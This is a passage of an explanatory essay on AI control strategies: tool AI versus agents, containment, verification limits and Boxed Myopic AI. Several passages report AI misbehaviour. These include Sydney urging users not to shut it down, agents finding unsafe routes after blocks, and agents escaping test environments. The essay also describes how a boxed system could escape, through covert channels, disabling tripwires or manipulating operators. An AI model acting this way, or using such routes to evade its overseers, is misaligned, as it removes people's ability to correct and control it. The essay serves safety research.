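Armstrong agrees that such a list would be valuable. Even if it contained only terrible plans, people would discover that the AI had misunderstood them, and they could correct it and try again. But he expects a real list to contain a huge number of variants of the terrible plans and perhaps none of the good ones. It would also be hard to tell which plans were terrible. An efficient plan would consist of steps such as running a program, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, and people would depend on the tool's summary to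 learn where those steps led.

Someone therefore has to define a good summary, which is difficult for the same reasons as defining a good explanation. Armstrong concludes that defining a good summary is nearly the whole problem. If the definition overlooked human autonomy, for instance, a summary could meet it and still favourably describe a plan that destroyed that autonomy. People cannot improve the definition by comparing sample summaries of plans they don't understand, because they can't tell which summaries are right. They could practise on small problems, but success there would not guarantee a fair summary of a plan that affected the whole future.

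Armstrong also argues that the search itself favours plans that people will not stop. If a plan required people to kill one person after another, they would soon notice and refuse to continue. A tool that predicted this failure would give the plan a low score. It would give a higher score to plans that people would willingly follow until it was too late to stop. Armstrong judges a tool to be slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, but prefers oracles.

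Whether this argument succeeds depends on how the tool scores plans. Readers of Armstrong's post discussed a tool that helps people build a sturdy bridge. It could look for the plan that would produce the sturdiest bridge if people followed it, or for the plan that makes a sturdy bridge most likely once people have seen it. The second method favors a persuasive plan over an equally good but less appealing one. Karnofsky's description fits the first method, so his claim that a tool has no reason to deceive is reasonable for a program that really does score plans this way.

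A designer could also tell the program to assume that people will complete every plan. Plans with hidden purposes would then have no advantage, and openly murderous plans would return to the list, where people could reject them. This would fix the search's bias toward plans that people won't stop, but it would not produce good summaries of complicated plans.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky sketched a program that turns a user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues from four main premises that this short description hides several unsolved problems.

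1. **A planner cannot examine every action.** Even Google Maps cannot check every route. A route planner can use a shortcut that guarantees a route within a known factor of the best, such as one that is at most 20 per cent longer. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for plans in general. The result will depend on which plans the search method finds easy to invent, as well as on what the user wants.
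2. **A planner that outperforms humanity has to do original research.** Like the people who worked on the Rubik's Cube, it would have to study the structure of a problem and write new programs. It would be much more than a fixed procedure for scoring options.
3. **People cannot evaluate the results for themselves.** Yudkowsky's example is a planner that recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer. The users cannot work out whether the protein will fold into the promised shape. If they ask another AI system to check, they are trusting that system instead.
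4. **Choosing what to tell them is an action with consequences.** If the program chooses explanations that make users' beliefs accurate, it could favour prophecies that fulfil themselves. A patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease might hear that death is certain, lose hope and die, which would make the answer accurate and the "cure" free. If the program instead chooses whatever leads to the best outcome, it may say false things that lead people there.

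Yudkowsky wrote that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but that judging this would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely how much safety people gain by having to approve a plan.

Karnofsky answered the fourth premise by proposing that plans be displayed with a fixed procedure that does not choose words for their effect on the user. This works for Google Maps because a map is a good format for almost any route. A plan for ending a recession has no such format. Yudkowsky doubted that a system with an alien way of planning could make itself understood without considering how people would interpret its statements.

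A broader reply is that Yudkowsky considered only a small part of the range of possible tools. His second premise applies to a planner that must outdo everything humanity has achieved, but Google Maps is useful without doing original research, and many tools lie between the two. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 partly support this reply, because they show that a tool can be far more capable than its users and still need little trust if they can check its answers. Yudkowsky's third and fourth premises are still a serious problem for plans that nobody can check.

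Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally works as a tool. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car changes its fuel mixture without its driver's. Factory robots move parts themselves instead of signalling to a worker to move them. People overestimate how often software asks for their input because they rarely notice the software that doesn't. He argued that programmers involve a person only when the person's advice is useful enough to justify the time and effort of getting it, and it usually isn't.

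### Why agents might win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extends this point about cost to predict that agents will replace tools. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the time.

Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the system becomes 100 times faster, it needs only 5.4 seconds, but the process still takes 65.4 seconds because of the approval. Removing the person would now make the process about 12 times as fast. The speedup from removing the person grows with every improvement in the system, even though approval still takes one minute.

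Over time, human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

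Gwern adds that few customers want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would rather not have to drive. Laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but the pressure to use them will remain. This argument is convincing for trading and driving, where decisions are frequent and customers can easily measure the results. It is weaker where a mistake would do far more harm than a delay, or where customers are paying partly for someone to take responsibility.

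Gwern's second claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It should often be better, because it can choose what to learn from.

For example, suppose an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at a given temperature. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the melting point to within one degree in ten tests. A system that has to learn from tests at random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests to do as well on average.

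The same advantage applies to computation and experiments. A system that can decide how long to think can spend more time on the difficult parts of a problem. A robot arm that learns only from recordings of random movements may never see a successful grip, whereas one that tries its best idea and learns from the result can keep improving. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in those games.

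These examples show that forbidding a system to make any choices while it learns would make it weaker, but not that the finished product has to act in the world. AlphaGo chose its moves in a simulated game, and the trained program could have displayed its chosen move for a person to play. Choosing which stored photograph to study next affects nobody outside the computer. Gwern's argument applies most directly to subjects that a system can learn only through real experiments, such as chemistry, because waiting for a person to approve each experiment would slow the learning.

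Karnofsky came to accept part of this case. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk. But when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he didn't see any AI researchers use the distinction to criticise it. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that with reinforcement learning it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and that the methods then advancing fastest made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

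### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that AI could become both general and superhuman without taking the form of a single agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that produces a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. Translating a document fits this definition, but making a company as rich as possible, indefinitely, does not.

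The collection of services becomes general because it includes the service of developing new ones. If people need a system that designs bridges, other systems can develop it. AI could improve rapidly without any system having to rewrite itself, because some systems would invent better methods and others would use them to build better products. Agents could exist too, but as one kind of product among many.

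Drexler applies the model to cancer research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler points out that medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and treating patients. A separate system could do each job, and people would continue to decide which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients, as the law often requires. None of the systems would need a definition of human welfare. Drexler also thinks a system can do such work well without a formal specification, as translation software already does.

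He accepts that competition will lead people to give AI direct control of fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. But he expects people to keep control of strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick from a short list. A strategy could also allow for immediate responses to events. American nuclear plans do this, although officials spent decades writing them.

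By Amdahl's law, removing people from strategic choices saves little time when those choices are a small part of the work, but their share grows as AI speeds up the rest. If a company takes one day to choose a strategy and a year to carry it out, removing people from the choice would save less than 0.3 per cent of the time. If AI reduced the year to a week, that day would be an eighth of the total. People can also lose control of a strategy without delegating it, if thousands of fast machine decisions commit them to a course that nobody chose.

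Drexler's report emphasised many specialised systems, which now looks dated because a single language model can translate, write code and plan a research project. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the framework to such models, and still describes general intelligence as something that flexible systems of services can have. The definition of a service still applies, since a general model given a bounded task is delivering a service. However, the limits now come mainly from the person who assigns the task, because the model could attempt many others.

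Drexler acknowledges that comprehensive AI services would make it easier to build dangerous agents. He argues that people would by then have superintelligent advice and security services to protect them, and that anyone who chose an unsafe design would gain little from it. The second claim is doubtful, because many people without any malicious intent would pay for an agent that they could tell to earn money and then leave alone.

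### Limiting autonomy by law

If the market favours agents, governments could change the incentives through rules like those Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the gravest dangers come from systems that have all three. He wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of these or that people can reliably control.

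He proposes to do this mainly through liability. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody had been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Other systems would qualify for a "safe harbour", where the ordinary rules about fault would apply.

| System | What it lacks | Treatment under Aguirre's proposal |
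|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, without the extra liability |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower liability |
| Very capable general system that is "passive" | Autonomy | Lower liability |
| Full artificial general intelligence | Nothing | Strict liability, and court orders to stop dangerous work |

The "passive" system is close to Karnofsky's tool. Aguirre hopes companies would choose such designs without waiting for regulation, which can be slow. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But a customer can turn a passive model into an agent by adding a little software, as Tallinn pointed out to Karnofsky. A liability rule would therefore have to specify whether the model's developer or the person who added the software pays for the harm. If only the customer pays, developers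 could keep the safe harbour while selling a product they know most buyers will make autonomous.

Aguirre would deal with superintelligence separately, through an international limit on the computing power used to train or run any AI system. Very few companies make the specialised chips, which could enforce the limit themselves. For example, a chip might perform a set amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission.

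Aguirre acknowledges that such a limit would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, developers would need only about a hundredth as much computation after five years, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit. He also thinks a limit would have to be quite low to prevent every dangerous form of general AI. He therefore relies on liability and regulation to discourage autonomy.

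Aguirre later expanded the case for tools in a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, the proposals include limits on access, safeguards outside the AI system and international cooperation. Aguirre is open to more independent systems eventually, but he wants humanity to decide together whether to build them, after learning how to build and govern them safely.

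### The predictions and the record

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked readers of an online forum how the two sides' predictions had fared after 11 years. One reader, JP Addison, answered that both had been fairly wrong, because language models were much more general than believers in tools had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who would have expected such general ability to require agency. Addison credited Karnofsky with the narrower claim that advanced AI need not be an agent, but still expected agents to arrive.

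Other readers disagreed about how to describe the same models. Habryka replied that language models predict the behaviour of people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to shut it down. Addison answered that the models should be judged against what one would expect from an AI able to pass a law-school admission test. By that standard, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was disappointing because testers had to coax it into taking even simple steps on its own.

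Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would move towards agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He would consider himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people, unless this was because people had coordinated to slow the development of agents.

The five years end in April 2028, but the answer is already clear. By late 2026, leading models routinely worked as agents, alone or in teams such as the one that wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky and Gwern were therefore right that development would move toward agents, although models gained general ability some years before they gained much agency.

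That interval is good evidence that capable tools are possible. The chatbots of 2023 answered questions on almost any subject and left any action to people. Karnofsky was less accurate about how such tools would work internally. He imagined a program with separate steps for scoring and display, whose reasoning people could inspect, but a language model produces its answer from billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way.

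The record is less informative about safety, because neither tools nor agents have yet had the abilities that worried Yudkowsky most. Experience with weaker systems favors tools somewhat. When software blocked the unsafe actions of the customer-service agents described earlier, they found other unsafe routes. A tool proposing the same transactions would have had to wait each time for a person, who could have caught the obvious mistakes, though approval adds little when operators do not understand what they approve. RobertM, another participant in West's discussion, thought the distinction between tools and agents basically irrelevant to safety, since a plan good enough to reshape the world is dangerous whoever carries it out. This is a fair point about the most powerful plans, but most software mistakes are ordinary ones that a person can notice and reverse.

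The evidence is much clearer on whether developers will stop at tools. They had useful tools in 2023 and went on to build agents. RobertM noted that even when a laboratory did not give its model the means to act, members of the public quickly did. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which builds these systems. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that many of those developing AI do not want to slow down at all, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they accept them. He also thinks that little would change if the more cautious developers withdrew. If he is right, an agreement among cautious companies to build only tools would not be enough, and rules like Aguirre's would have to bind companies that see no reason for them.

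## Keeping a capable system confined

Developers who build agents instead of tools can still limit what those agents can reach. Containment restricts the channels between a system and the outside world, so developers don't have to know the system's goals or specify better ones. A sealed computer blocks the same channels whether it runs a route planner or an agent with hidden aims, whereas a counterfactual oracle is safe only if it pursues the reward its designers chose.

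Containment also gives people time to study a system before they decide whether to release it. They need that time most when they know least about the system. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing whether a system is dangerous may itself be dangerous. They expect many systems under test to share instrumental goals such as passing the test and gaining some influence over the world outside it.

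Confining a system also makes other safeguards work better. A tripwire, for example, is an automatic check that shuts a system down if it does something forbidden. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock and colleagues, 2017), a system with full control of its hardware might remove its tripwires, but barriers inside the container could stop it from disabling them or learning what they are. The paper recommends several overlapping layers of containment, with detectors that let developers shut the system down if it breaks through one layer.

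Extra layers of confinement help most if they fail independently, as with comparing the answers of several oracles. But a system that is very good at finding software bugs may find one in every layer.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists met a version of this problem when customers began to share computers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, as a company might run a stranger's payroll program on its staff records. The computer can already stop the program from reading any other data, but the confinement problem is to stop it from passing on the records it was given. Lampson thought leaks especially troublesome because they usually leave no trace, whereas a program that does its job badly produces evidence, such as wrong payslips.

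Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the program can write something that an outsider later reads. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, carry information out for a proper reason. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, were never meant to carry information.

The program would be confined if it could not call any other program and kept no memory between uses. But almost everything a program does involves the operating system, so forbidding such calls is impractical. Lampson proposed instead that everything the program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer. The customer should also decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the company could work out the bill itself from published prices, so that the program cannot vary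 it. If that is too burdensome, the customer can limit the leak instead. A bill that can only be one of 16 amounts carries at most 4 bits, so a 4,000-bit secret would need at least 1,000 bills.

These rules work only for channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list consisted of the examples he could think of.

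The rule that the contents of legitimate channels must be settled in advance is unusable for a boxed AI. The company can apply it to the bill because it does not hope to learn anything from the bill. An oracle would be of no use to its operators if they had to decide beforehand what its answer would contain.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether people could create advanced AI in a virtual world from which nothing leaks out. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a useful system has to affect people somehow, and even watching it lets information out. He thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would. He still recommended confinement for earlier and less capable systems, as safer than giving them bodies in the physical world.

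### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues describe a container as an addition to the software beneath an AI system that keeps the system within the limits its developers expect. They set six requirements for a container.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | Developers know everything the system interacts with |
| Trustworthy logs | Developers see the computation that took place, not a version the system chose to show |
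| Reliable checks | Tripwires can stop the system, which can neither remove them nor examine them closely |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs produce the same behaviour again, so people can study it |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after each test |
| Test isolation | Experiments that share hardware cannot exchange information |

Trustworthy logs and reproducibility matter because people use test results to decide whether to release a system. They do little to prevent escape, but even a container that held perfectly could lead people to release the wrong system if it gave misleading results.

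Air-gapping, or disconnecting the computer from every network, helps mainly with the first requirement and does not protect the logs. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build a suitable container by combining existing techniques with a few new parts.

Babcock and colleagues classified containment by how much it hinders a system's use or development. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment makes the system much less useful. An off switch within easy reach is light, while allowing only a few multiple-choice answers is heavy. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and Babcock and colleagues thought competitive developers would not adopt them. The researchers thought light containment was enough for the AI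 research of 2016, but probably not for systems that could improve themselves. A developer who waits for proof that a system needs heavier containment may therefore be running it in a container that is too weak.

### Physical isolation and simulated worlds

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed physical isolation and simulated worlds in their paper on controlling oracles. Physical isolation means cutting the machine's links with the outside, except those its operators use to ask questions and read answers. Shielding can block radio signals, and a separate power supply removes another connection. Some other links have to remain, because a computer that uses 10 kilowatts of electricity must release 10 kilowatts of heat.

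Physical isolation has the advantage that physics, unlike software, has few undiscovered loopholes at the scale of a room. But it doesn't restrict what the system's answers contain, and it rules out many uses. An isolated system cannot follow the news, run an experiment in a distant laboratory or serve millions of people over the internet, so isolation suits an oracle much better than an agent.

A simulated world confines a system by restricting what it perceives. The system acts freely in a virtual environment, and people watch how it behaves there before giving it any access to the real one. They can test it in many environments and slow the simulation down if they become worried. The system's behavior would be good evidence about its goals if it acted in the simulation as it would outside.

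Chalmers argued that designers who confine an AI to a simulated world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. A system that had read human texts could build a good model of human psychology, and might then choose its behaviour for its effect on the observers. Even without any texts, the simulated world itself contains clues, since people designed it. A world with unusually simple physics, where every puzzle has a solution, looks as if somebody made it for a purpose.

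Withholding information about people from the system also removes most of the reasons for building it. It could work on abstract mathematics, but it could not help much with understanding a disease without information about human bodies, or a recession without information about how people spend money. Today's language models present a more basic difficulty, because they learn their abilities from human writing, which includes discussions of simulations and AI tests. Putting such a model in a simulated world would not remove what it has learned about the real one, so developers would have to train a different kind of system inside the simulation from the beginning.

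### A program that detects all harm

Before opening the box, operators might run a program to check whether the system inside will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such checker can give the right answer for every program. The proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable: no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

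Suppose that there were a program Harm(R, D) that always finished, and correctly reported whether running program R on input D would harm people.

1. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running T on I is an isolated calculation, which harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and never reaches the harmful instruction if T runs forever.
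4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops on I, and the answer "harmless" means that it does not.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To classify the corresponding HaltHarm correctly, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists.

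The argument applies to more than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello".

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Checking the machine for harm would then involve checking arbitrary programs, so no single algorithm could contain it in this sense. They conclude that, at best, people would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

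### A limit based on Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026), Hasan looks for a limit in the information that a system handles. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to print it is to copy it out.

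Hasan writes each action of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the rule the output should obey. For a self-driving car, x might contain the camera images, the decision to brake and a rule about stopping distances. The theorem concerns any fixed proof system that never proves anything false and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For some threshold n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "x obeys the rule, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

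1. Suppose that the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one of a statement of this form, and then prints the x in that statement.
3. The program consists of fixed instructions for listing proofs, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes about 20. Its total length is about 10,020 bits.
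4. The program prints x, so the complexity of x is at most about 10,020. But the system proved that it is more than 1,000,000, and the system never proves anything false. This is a contradiction, so it cannot prove the statement.

This is sound, and it closely follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result about proofs of complexity alone. However, Hasan also concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every action that obeys the rule once complexity passes some bound. This stronger claim does not follow, because the theorem only rules out proving both halves of the statement together.

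Suppose the rule is that the car must drive at less than 50 kilometres per hour. The camera images may be as complex as a million coin tosses, but to prove that a chosen speed of 30 obeys the rule, a verifier only has to compare 30 with 50. It can do this for every permitted speed and every possible image. It cannot prove that the images are complex, but safety doesn't depend on that. Some rules are beyond a fixed verifier because they raise questions like the halting problem, not because the images are complex.

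Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output so that a checker can verify it separately. This is good advice for the same reasons that it is good to require proofs from an untrusted oracle. It also depends on the stronger conclusion being wrong, because if that conclusion were right, there would be no proof that the output obeys the rule.

### Rejecting whatever nobody can prove safe

An engineer doesn't have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, compares the impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, though people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers containment unlikely to succeed, notes that the impossibility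 proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

A checker can avoid the impossibility result if it may answer "unknown" and the operators treat that answer as a refusal. It might approve only programs that have no loops and no forbidden instructions, and reject everything else, including HaltHarm. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that does the kind of harm it was built to detect. Alfonseca and colleagues define a control strategy as one that allows every harmless program, which excludes such a checker. The unavoidable errors they describe can therefore all be refusals of harmless programs.

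In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, rather than build an arbitrary system and try to judge it afterwards. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always stops. Testing it on every input of a given length is possible in principle but impractical even for 300-bit inputs, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

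A less demanding method is to check each output separately. In the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, a second program, the judge, either approves an output or replaces it with a harmless default. This guarantee can fail if a developer runs the network in a loop to make it an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only single outputs. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps makes it decidable again whether the guarantee holds. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which is again a problem of specification.

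Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have to be too general for engineers to restrict themselves to programs they can verify, since people want its help with problems like epidemics and climate change. They use busy beavers to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols among all programs that eventually stop and have the same number of internal states. When the paper was written, nobody could prove that the best known five-state candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 other machines had neither stopped nor been shown to run forever. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

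In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the five-state busy beaver candidate is the champion, and verified the proof with the proof checker Coq. Settling this case took decades, which supports the claim that small programs can be extremely hard to analyse. But a busy beaver is one of the hardest programs of its size to analyse, and engineers can deliberately write programs that are easy to analyse. The relevant question is how capable a system can be if its developers write only programs of that kind.

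CSER argues that a confined system could be very capable, because an AI can be useful without running arbitrary programs as subroutines. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2021, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs. Developers can still limit how long those programs run and what they can access. One can always determine whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. But determining whether a permitted action would harm anyone requires a model of the world outside the computer.

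### What the proofs about seL4 cover

Keeping one program out of another's memory requires no model of the outside world, and engineers have proved that the seL4 kernel can do it. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the main proof in 2009 using the theorem prover Isabelle. It shows that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a formal specification requires, for every possible input and sequence of events. The proof was more than 20 times as long as the code.

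Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. In an AI container, such a kernel could keep the AI system away from the container's tripwires and logs. Even a capable system could not exploit a memory error in the kernel's C code, because the code has none.

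The proofs leave out several things that matter to a container:

- **Hardware.** They assume that the processor and memory behave as their makers describe. Babcock and colleagues mention that some calculations can cause a hardware fault that corrupts memory, even when the software is correct.
- **Timing.** The proof about reading data does not cover how long operations take. Timing can therefore still carry information from one program to another, as in Lampson's covert channels.
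- **Configuration.** The kernel enforces whatever permissions people give it. If they mistakenly let the AI system write to the logs, the kernel will correctly allow it to do so.

In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many common processors that could let programs read data they had no permission to read. The proofs about seL4 remained valid, but they depended on an assumption about hardware that was false for the affected processors, so they no longer guaranteed that secrets were safe on them.

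The size of software also limits what can be verified. A kernel of 8,700 lines is small enough to verify because it leaves almost everything else to other programs. A large AI model also needs software for its graphics processors, storage and network, and people have verified very little of it. The kernel can keep faults in this software from spreading to programs that do not depend on it, but it cannot make the software correct.

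*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a small framework for AI agents emits only permitted actions, whatever the AI model requests. The proof assumes that every outside effect passes through the framework and that the layers beneath it work. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that test environments had failed to contain AI agents that year, and Anthropic reported such failures in October. These failures are stronger evidence against the environments developers use than against the stricter designs researchers have proposed.

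### Boxed Myopic AI

A container may have undiscovered faults, so it helps if the system inside has nothing to gain by leaving. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), which combines a physical box with episodic reward. Each episode is a single session with an operator.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. At each step, it displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the remaining steps earn 0. If the operator leaves after the fourth step of a ten-step episode, BoMAI earns at most 4 out of a possible 10. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Outside influence is therefore useless to it,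 even if it can see how to get some.

This makes BoMAI, unlike AIXI, an exception to the usual argument that a capable agent has a reason to seek power. Inside the room, however, BoMAI could still gain by influencing the operator who types the rewards, so the exception covers only power over the outside world.

BoMAI also has to learn that the outside world cannot increase its reward. It starts with a large set of possible world models and plans each episode with the one that is most probable given its experience. But, as with AIXI and its teacher's button, BoMAI may be unable to tell from experience whether the reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. A model that treats the stored number as the reward would give BoMAI a reason to influence events outside, because someone might alter the memory after leaving the room.

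Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in an episode never depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. To favour benign models, they multiply each model's initial probability by βˡ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses to predict what happens during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. During the episode, a benign model needs to track only the room, and can compute what happens in the rest of the world afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode as well. If it uses 1,020 cells where a benign model uses 1,000, and β is one half, the penalty makes it about a million times less probable at the start relative to the benign model.

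According to the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

1. After enough episodes, the model that BoMAI uses predicts its experience accurately.
2. By assumption, any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the real environment.
3. If β is small enough, it is very likely that BoMAI will eventually stop using models that need more memory than that.
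4. The model it uses must then be benign, because an accurate model that was not benign would need too much memory.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. BoMAI asks for the mentor's help less often as it learns. Together, the theorems describe a system that would become at least as good as a person at any task the operator can reward, without seeking power outside the room.

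Step 2 is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues support it by observing that programs that did well on a public set of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. This fits the idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it is far from testing the assumption. They also warn that a diagram in which the system has no incentive to affect the outside world, like those used to analyse counterfactual oracles, does not guarantee good behaviour, because the system's own model of the world may match a different diagram.

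The theorems also assume that the real environment is among BoMAI's models. Guaranteeing this requires a set of models so large that no computer could run the method, since BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The room must let no information out while the door is closed, which is Lampson's confinement problem again. The computer must also be free from tampering, and Cohen and colleagues specify that it run a formally verified operating system.

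Even if every assumption holds, the safety theorem does not give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before it uses only benign models. A small β makes eventual safety more likely but can also slow learning. Suppose the true model uses 1,000 memory cells and a false one uses 900. The memory penalty multiplies the false model's starting odds against the true one by 2¹⁰⁰ if β is one half, and by 10¹⁰⁰ if β is one tenth. BoMAI would need more than three times as much evidence, measured in bits, to cancel the second advantage. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before BoMAI settles on benign models. It compares BoMAI to methods that are impractical but can guide the design of practical ones.

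Ending the reward when the door opens does not require the impractical parts of BoMAI. Developers could train an ordinary system with episodic reward and run it in a sealed room, although the theorem would not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so its answers need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a wrong one. The ordinary system would have the same problem.

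## What depends on the human operators

In Boxed Myopic AI, the operator in the sealed room has to decide how much reward each reply deserves, and no theorem determines the amount. The other strategies also rely on people to choose the questions, judge the answers, act on them and keep the restrictions in place.

| Strategy | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Choose the theorem and make sure the formal statement means what they intend |
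| Verified system | Choose the safety limit and notice when the world stops fitting the model |
| Counterfactual oracle | Leave erased answers unread, even when they need one urgently |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Write a list on which every answer is harmless |
| Scientist AI | Set the acceptable level of harm and control who can attach the predictor to an agent |
| Tool AI | Understand a plan well enough to reject a bad one |
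| Containment | Keep the box closed |

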